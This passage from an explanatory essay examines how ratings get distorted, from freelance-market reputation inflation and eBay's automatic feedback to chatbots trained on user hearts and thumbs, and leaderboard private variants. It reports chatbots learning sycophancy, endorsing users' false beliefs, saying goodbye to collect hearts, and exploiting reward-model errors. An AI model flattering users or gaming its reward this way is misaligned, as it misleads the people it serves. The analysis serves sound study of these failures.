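Scores can also rise over time, whereas the effects described so far could produce a level bias, with scores that are too high but stable. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports that average public ratings on one large online labour market, where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

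Missing ratings are unlikely to be the main cause, because about 82% of employers left feedback. Freelancers also could not retaliate with a bad rating of their own, because each party had 14 days to rate the other and the platform revealed both ratings together.

Scores might have risen because the work really improved. Freelancers could have gained experience, the weakest could have left, and better search tools could have matched employers with more suitable people. Filippas and colleagues couldn't measure every such change, so they looked for other signs of employer satisfaction, reasoning that a real improvement should show up there too.

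The platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again. Employers knew that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave four or more stars in public. Almost no employers praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

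In June 2014 the platform replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly, and the two moved apart by 3.5 percentage points. If better work had driven the public ratings up, the private scores should have risen as well.

The private scores cover only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the rating predicted from the text reached only 4.25. Warmer comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise. The remaining 0.61, or about two thirds, is inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

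The evidence that standards fell is stronger than the estimate of how much of the rise this explains. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The method underestimates inflation if comments inflate too, as can happen when "great" replaces "good". It would overestimate inflation if employers' comments had become less positive for the same quality of work, but Filippas and colleagues found no evidence of this.

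### When the private scores became public

In March 2015 the platform started showing each freelancer's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given each score.

Private scores began to rise at once, while the scores predicted from employers' comments barely moved. The gap widened by 0.13 points on average. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, about half of that appeared immediately, and the gap then grew by roughly 0.01 points a month. These amounts are small on a ten-point scale, but the same employers had been scoring more harshly before the change.

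Employers had little reason to fear that a freelancer would identify them. Filippas and colleagues therefore attribute much of the rise to guilt, since a low score could now lead to a freelancer losing work. A 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* mentions that, in the platform's own surveys, some employers said they feared retaliation, such as complaints or a refusal to cooperate, while others said they did not want to harm the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers started asking for good scores once the scores mattered, and employers gave in.

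### Why the scores kept rising

Filippas and colleagues argue that any given rating does more harm as other ratings go up. This could explain why scores rise year after year, whereas a constant dislike of giving bad ratings would only make them too high. In early 2007, four stars was above the platform's average. Between 2014 and 2016, only about 9% of jobs received four stars or fewer, so a four-star rating put a freelancer near the bottom. An employer who would once have given four stars for decent work now had to choose between giving five and damaging the freelancer's prospects. Each employer who chose five raised the average slightly and made four stars more damaging for the next freelancer. Ratings therefore drift further from employers' satisfaction even if the work stays the same.

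A rare bad rating can do a lot of harm to the person who receives it. Garg and Johari cite a finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that an eBay seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. They also note that an average of 4.6 stars could put an Uber driver at risk of removal from the platform. A passenger who thinks of four stars as "good" may not realise that it is below that threshold. Passengers who do realise this have a reason to give five. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* reported another reason, which was that Uber would make riders explain any lower rating.

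The formal model in *Reputation Inflation* does not reproduce this account of growing harm. Employers in the model can give only a good or a bad rating. They get some satisfaction from being honest, but they also feel a fraction of the loss that a bad rating causes the freelancer. When this share of the loss is larger than the satisfaction, they give bad work a good rating.

Suppose half of all freelancers succeed on 80% of jobs and the other half on 20%. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer whose last rating was good will succeed on the next job 68% of the time, and one whose last rating was bad 32% of the time. Pay follows these expected success rates, which are 36 points lower after a bad rating than after a good one. Now suppose almost every employer gives a good rating regardless of how the job went. A good rating then carries almost no information and predicts a success rate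 of about 50%. The few bad ratings are still honest and predict 32%, so the gap shrinks to about 18 points.

The penalty therefore shrinks as inflation spreads, so inflation limits itself. Ratings rise in the model because employers start out honest and some begin to lie, quickly at first and then more slowly, until the share who lie is stable. The model has only two ratings, so it can't represent four stars turning from a compliment into a warning, which is central to the verbal argument. The real scores are consistent with both the model and the verbal argument. Nearly half of the nine-year rise came in 2007 alone, which fits the model's slowing rise, but any score rises more slowly as it approaches the top of its scale.

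Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues studied, for freelance work, home-sharing, equipment rental and local services. In each, one person rates another whose income may depend on the rating. Ratings of products and businesses show a different pattern. Studies of Amazon that Filippas and colleagues cite found that reviews became more negative over time. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) reports an average user rating of 3.79 on Yelp, where people mostly review restaurants. Even that average may be high for a reason other than missing criticism, since people choose restaurants they expect to like.

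### Silence as evidence

Missing ratings are easier to detect than inflated ones. When a dissatisfied buyer leaves no rating, anyone who knows the number of sales can include that sale in a count of unrated sales. But when a dissatisfied employer gives five stars, the record is identical to one left by a satisfied employer.

Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model implies that, out of 1,000 sales, 321 buyers stayed silent, of whom 143 were satisfied and 178 were not. About 55% of silent buyers were therefore dissatisfied, compared with about 1% of buyers who posted a rating.

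Nosko and Tadelis scored eBay sellers by dividing each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales instead of by the number of ratings, and called the result "effective percent positive". The score distinguished between sellers whose ordinary percentages were nearly identical. Buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with a high-scoring seller, so the score captured something about their experience that they had not reported.

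The table compares two invented sellers. Its last two rows show what happens if the platform adds a positive rating to 90% of the sales that buyers left unrated.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive ratings | 693 | 396 |
| Negative ratings | 7 | 4 |
| No rating | 300 | 600 |
| Positive share of ratings | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Positive share of sales | 69.3% | 39.6% |
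| Positive share of ratings, after automatic ratings | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Positive share of sales, after automatic ratings | 96.3% | 93.6% |

The two sellers are equal on the usual measure, but dividing by sales puts A thirty points ahead. B's customers were not necessarily unhappier, because people also stay silent for reasons unrelated to quality. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less likely to rate sellers who already had a high feedback score, perhaps because an established seller needs the help less. A score based on all sales would penalise such sellers for being established.

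Silence is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction when most people are silent. In 2025, eBay said that only about one in three buyers leaves feedback (cllct, *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature*). In the 2002 coin auctions, two in three did. Suppose 80% of buyers are satisfied and 40% of them post a rating, while only 5% of the dissatisfied do. A third of all buyers then post, and 28% of the silent ones are dissatisfied, not far above the 20% among all buyers.

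The last two rows of the table reflect eBay's current practice. Since late April 2025, according to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, UK sellers have automatically received a positive rating when a tracked parcel arrives on time and the buyer has neither left feedback nor reported a problem within seven days. eBay reasons that most sales go smoothly and sellers deserve credit for them. On-time delivery without a dispute is some evidence of a good sale, and buyers can still replace the automatic rating with their own. But eBay now also counts mildly disappointed buyers who say nothing as satisfied.

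In the example, the automatic ratings push B's percentage above A's because B had more buyers who left no rating themselves. They also shrink the gap between the sellers' positive shares of sales from thirty percentage points to less than three. Each automatic rating carries the message "Order completed successfully - tracked and on time", so a careful reader could ignore them, but they still count towards the seller's percentage. eBay introduced automatic ratings in the United States in September 2025 and in Australia in March 2026. In *Get recognised for great service*, eBay tells sellers that it does not notify Australian buyers when it leaves a rating on their behalf.

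## User reactions as training data for chatbots

Ratings on eBay describe sellers, but a chatbot's developer can also use ratings to train the model to give answers that users rate well. The model learns whatever attracts praise, whether or not it makes an answer better, so a bias in the ratings becomes a bias in the chatbot and can grow with each round of training.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

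Developers usually pay annotators to compare answers according to written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. The Meta team instead trained a chatbot on reactions from users. People using the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

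Meta AI also collected thumbs up and thumbs down. The team preferred hearts partly because they were the best predictor of whether new users came back. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. These links held after the team controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day.

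An 8% rise in the odds would take a retention rate of 50% to about 52%, and a ten-point difference in the chance of a heart is huge when the average message has a one in a thousand chance of getting one. The link may also depend more on the users than on the answers, since people who enjoy chatbots are likely both to give hearts and to return. The link is still some evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing mood.

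The team built a dataset of one million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label of 1 if the user gave the answer a heart and 0 if not. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 answers with hearts, so the team oversampled these to make up 10% of the data. The team then trained a reward model to predict the label.

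Finally, they trained three versions of a chatbot against several reward models at once. In every version, a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons had a weight of 0.7 and a safety model had a weight of 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made answers like the top-scoring one more likely. The team also applied the usual penalty for moving the chatbot far from its starting point.

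### What a missing heart means

An answer is labeled 0 whether the user disliked it, was indifferent to it, or liked it but didn't react. The last case must be common. If users liked even one answer in ten, 99% of the answers they liked were still labeled 0.

Assuming that only people who like an answer give it a heart, the quantity that the reward model estimates is a product:

chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the answer × chance that a user who likes it reacts

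The share of users who heart an answer is the share who like it multiplied by the share of those who react, and training can raise either factor. Suppose 80% of users like an answer that asks a useful clarifying question, but only 0.05% of those users react because the conversation is still under way. Suppose 60% like a warm goodbye, and 0.25% of those users react. The question then gets hearts from 0.04% of users and the goodbye from 0.15%, so the reward model should score the goodbye almost four times as high, although fewer people like it.

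Oversampling doesn't help with this. It multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of answer, which gives the model more positive examples but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Silence was useful as evidence of dissatisfaction for eBay sellers, but it isn't much use here because 999 in 1,000 messages get no heart.

Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from individually labelled answers instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset of annotators' choices, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if the annotator had rejected it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But every 0 in that dataset marked an answer that an annotator had actually rejected. The test therefore supports training on individual labels when the negative labels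 reflect real rejections, but it doesn't show what happens when most of them only mean that the user didn't react.

### What training on hearts changed

The team then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
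| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same users.

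Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in a reward model like this one. If the scores are on the model's original scale, the aggressive version's 0.25-point drop implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's drop implies about 52%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a fair description of helpfulness in the moderate version but not in the aggressive one.

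The chatbot learned to end conversations because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one example the chatbot answered a greeting with a farewell, and in another the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because questions keep a conversation going. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed.

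The heart model also gave low scores to some proper refusals. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request, even when the refusal was right. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety model to offset the low scores. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

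The heart model was good at forecasting how users would react to ordinary updates. The team had it score ten earlier chatbots on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those chatbots had produced in live tests. But none of the ten had been optimised for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that hearts remain a good guide to satisfaction once a chatbot is trained to collect them, and the goodbyes suggest that they become a worse one.

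### Adding a thumbs-down

A negative button can help distinguish users who dislike an answer from those who simply don't react. In the invented example below, 10,000 users see a plain answer and another 10,000 see a charming but less useful one. Users who like the charming answer are twice as likely to give it a heart as users who like the plain one.

| | Plain answer | Charming answer |
|---|---|---|
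| Users who like it | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Users who are indifferent | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Users who dislike it | 100 | 3,000 |
| Hearts | 8 | 12 |
| Answers labelled 0 | 9,992 | 9,988 |
| Thumbs down, if 1% of those who dislike it react | 1 | 30 |

Training a model on hearts alone would favor the charming answer, because hearts don't record the 3,000 people who disliked it. A thumbs-down count would reveal their dislike even if only 1% of them reported it.

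This works because the users in the example know that they dislike the answer. When an answer is factually wrong, users often don't realize there is anything to dislike. Suppose 10,000 users believe that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and ask a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot corrects half of them, which pleases 3,500 and annoys 1,500. If 2% of each group react, the correction gets 70 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The chatbot tells the other half that they are right, which pleases 4,750 and leaves 250 dissatisfied for some other reason. At the same 2% reaction rate, this answer gets 95 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down. The false answer therefore has 95% approval, compared with 70% for the true one.

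Pleased and displeased users were equally likely to react, so their reactions are a balanced measure of satisfaction. They are still a one-sided measure of accuracy, because hardly anyone who received the false answer was in a position to object to it. Weighting the data to make up for missing ratings would not change the result, since the ratings already represent what users felt.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that Claude would leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000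 conversations.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average. This was true for all three kinds of risk and consistent across subjects.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot, but well below average where they had acted on its advice or adopted its value judgments in ways that conflicted with their own values. Some people, for example, had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it. The researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low approval partly reflects how they were selected. Even so, the contrast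 is what one would expect if people use thumbs down for harms they notice, since someone who still believes a false story has no reason to complain about it.

The study can't establish that the risky behaviour caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who want help with a personal crisis may also rate a chatbot differently from people who want help with a spreadsheet, although the consistency across subjects makes this explanation less likely.

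Some users do notice flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and their comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users complained about constant praise. Some had exposed the chatbot's sycophancy by asking about things they already knew, proposing business ideas they knew were weak, or checking its answers against another source. These methods all require knowledge from outside the conversation, which a person with a sincere question may not have. Other users, including some who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted affirmation and valued it. The researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common either attitude is.

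### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as training data and still released a model that flattered users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

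OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not only the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" towards sycophancy when combined, although each had looked beneficial separately. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases,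 but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, such as retraining the model without it, so claiming that thumbs data caused the problem goes further than OpenAI did. Its explanation is plausible, though, because adding a new reward can change a model's behaviour even if the old rewards stay in place. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one two points higher. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs and 0.7 on the primary signal, the honest answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. A modest change in the weights, to 0.4 and 0.6, puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training favours it instead.

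OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the favourable results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

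The user test was a weak check on the training because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs, users' choices between answers, and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs makes a model more flattering, and users reward flattery with thumbs up, the flattery will also improve the model's test results. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give their judgments more weight, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. These measures concern testing and approval, and OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward.

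### How preference training amplifies agreement

Developers can avoid the problem of users not reacting by asking people to choose between two answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how training on such comparisons can still make a model more likely to endorse falsehoods.

They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training raises the probability of high-reward answers, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution to this problem, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has the same reward and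 so does every correcting answer. Then:

new odds of agreement = original odds × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction. The table shows how often the model agrees with the false belief after training.

| Original rate of agreement | Gap | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | +1 | 3% | 7% |

Stronger training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief if agreement receives higher reward on average than correction, and makes the model more truthful if correction receives higher reward. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training changes little.

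When rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, comparing the two groups' average rewards is reliable only for weak training. Strong training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few corrections with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for agreement, and the reverse can also happen.

The gap comes from the people who compare answers. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if this model fits people's choices, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them are positive. A majority for agreement is not enough, because strong rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing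 answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where it is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with the user over factual accuracy. They adapted questions from standard tests of factual knowledge so that the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

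They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N selection. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on the prompts where the first test had found a higher reward for agreement, and less common on the others. A version of the model that had gone through preference training was more sycophantic overall than this one.

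These experiments give stronger evidence that rewards affect a chatbot's behaviour than that human bias affects rewards, a claim that rests on the theory. The reward models were also fairly small. Different instructions produced the two sets of answers, so the agreeing answers may have scored well partly because they were more confident or encouraging. The finding for the majority of prompts, where the reward models favoured correction, matters as much as the finding for the minority, because optimising against reward models that favour correction makes a chatbot more accurate.

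*Who's in Charge?* contains a comparable test on a commercial reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the samples grew. Users' thumbs ratings favoured such conversations, but this reward model neither noticeably encouraged nor discouraged them. The small average change could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

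Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. An independent rater may not have the same misconception. If they are right, thumbs and hearts are a riskier source of training data than annotators' comparisons, since the person who reacts to an answer is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt.

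Most sycophancy may start before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that it arises mainly when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. It also objects that blaming users' preferences shifts attention from the decisions of developers, who tend to benefit when sycophancy makes people use a product more. The theory of amplification is compatible with an early origin, because it needs a model that already agrees with some false beliefs, but the two accounts differ over how much preference training adds to sycophancy. This matters in practice because better feedback can't remove a habit that the model acquired before anyone rated its answers.

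Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the simplest case, the penalty should equal the gap, so that training doesn't change the rate of agreement. They prove that this correction changes the rest of the model's behaviour less than any other way of preventing an increase in sycophancy. It requires an automatic detector that recognises both explicit and implicit agreement, and training may exploit errors in the detector just as it exploits errors in the reward.

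### Using thumbs to rank answers instead

A different Meta team tried several kinds of user signal while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models. The stated aim was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a heart, thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. They gave four reasons why these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

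- Users tend to skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. The prediction therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Training on the prediction encourages flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer.
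- The prediction depends too heavily on how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

The first two reasons match what happened with hearts. An answer can score well, whatever its quality, because it comes at a moment when people react. Thumbs up have the same weakness, and a thumbs-down button doesn't remove it.

Nie and colleagues monitored each new version with two reward models, one trained on conversations from real users and the other on conversations from internal testers. The first scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, but the second did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and the amount they used them fell by 2.9%, which may be due to chance. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in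 the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. These reward models were trained on preference comparisons, so version 12 is an example of over-optimisation in general, not a direct test of training on thumbs feedback.

Some unwanted habits have causes other than the reward. The team once hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

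Nie and colleagues kept two of the user signals, predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether the conversation would continue. Both closely tracked the team's main reward model across successive versions of the chatbot. The system generates several answers to a real user's message, ranks them by score, and keeps the best one as a training example if its score is high enough. The main score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and the two predictions serve as additional scores.

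Ranking is not safe in itself. The heart experiment also picked the best of four answers, and best-of-N selection amplified sycophancy in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. Here, the user signals have only a supporting role, and each round of selection can choose only among answers the existing models already produce, which limits the damage. Seven of the eight versions the team released to the public increased engagement. This is good evidence that a developer can learn from users' behaviour without the runaway goodbyes of the heart experiment, but engagement does not show whether the answers were true or good for the people who received them.

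## Leaderboards that publish only the scores a developer chooses

A vote for one answer on Arena is also a vote against the other, so Arena records criticism as well as praise, unlike a chat window that offers only a heart button. But whole scores can still be missing from its leaderboard. In early 2025, a developer could enter many unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and release only the best. Arena did not publish the other scores. These hidden entries, or *private variants*, led to a public dispute between Arena and a group of researchers, much of it about arithmetic.

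### From votes to an Arena score

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to face, so Arena doesn't rank models by win rate. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model a strength β and assumes that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(β of B − β of A))

The usual reward model makes the same assumption about two answers. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them:

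Arena score = 1000 + β × 400 / ln 10

Only the gaps between scores matter. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes for every one it loses, while a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes and a 17-point lead 52%. Arena can also compare two models that have never met. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, Arena's method predicts that A would beat C.

A score based on few votes is noisy. For evenly matched models, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so one model's score is right on average. But the highest of several scores tends to be too high, because a score is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

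### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of 2 million Arena battles (head-to-head comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public records appeared to leave out private variants, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025. In most of these, they asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. This did not affect any scores, because Arena discards votes from battles where a model reveals its identity.

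Models with names like "goose", "kronus" and "deep-inertia" answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, as well as 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 1 from the start-up Reka, but found none from university labs. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images had another 16 from Meta.

These counts rely on models' own statements about who trained them, which are sometimes wrong or missing. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, so the researchers had to assign them by model name instead. Another 14 models never named an owner, so the true totals could be higher.

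Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere or its research arm, and the others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere's models compete on Arena. The researchers disclose this connection and say they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they ran two trials with Cohere's models. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each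 time, even though the two models in the first trial were identical.

### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the size of the advantage and denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that large companies tested more because they built more models. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like OpenAI or xAI.

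It also objected to the trial with identical copies. Each score came with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the two ranges overlapped, so a 17-point gap was ordinary noise. (Arena quotes the lower score as 1054, not 1052.)

Most of the technical argument concerned a simulation in which Singh and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains from testing more variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out its statistical objections, Arena argues that the simulation merely drew random scores from a bell curve and recorded the highest. The gain therefore depended on the width of the curve, which the researchers chose and nothing about Arena determined. Arena also objects that the simulation mixed up random error in the scores with real differences between variants. It sees nothing wrong with a developer using votes to find its best model, since it considers helping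 people find good models the purpose of a benchmark.

Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, using real votes as the starting point. The best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Arena argued that even this advantage would disappear, because the released model keeps receiving votes from new users that played no part in its selection.

Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests its earlier policy had not made this clear. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

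### What the two trials can establish

Arena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is noise. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of one model would differ by 12 points on average. But this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, who offered the trial as an example of what a developer can gain from noise. The better of two such scores would be about 6 points too high on average.

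The two different versions probably did differ in how well voters liked them, though the evidence is thin. Their scores were 38 points apart, and the margin of error for that gap is about 34 points. The margins for the individual scores also overlap, but that is compatible with a real difference, because errors in two scores partly cancel and the margin for the gap is therefore smaller than the two margins added together. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so the gap may overstate the usual difference between candidates.

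### How many points selection can add

The size of the advantage depends on how many variants a developer tests and how widely their scores vary. If the scores are draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with 2 variants, 1.54 with 10, 2.00 with 27 and 2.25 with 50. Multiplying these figures by the standard deviation gives the expected advantage in points.

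If the variants are equally good, their scores differ only through sampling error, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 then scores about 14 points too high, in the same range as Arena's 11. Part of the difference may come from ties, which make scores less noisy but are ignored in this calculation. If a third of votes were ties, the 14 points would fall to about 12.

Singh and colleagues consider identical variants unrealistic, and in an appendix they assume that variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the sampling error gives observed scores a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, so the best of 50 would appear 47 points above the average variant. True differences account for 91% of the variance in observed scores, and therefore, on average, for 91% of the winner's lead.

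The table applies both calculations to different numbers of variants, with 3,000 votes for each variant.

| Private variants | Luck, if all are equally good | Winner's lead over the average, if they differ | Real part of the lead | Luck in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |
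| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 43 points | 4 points |

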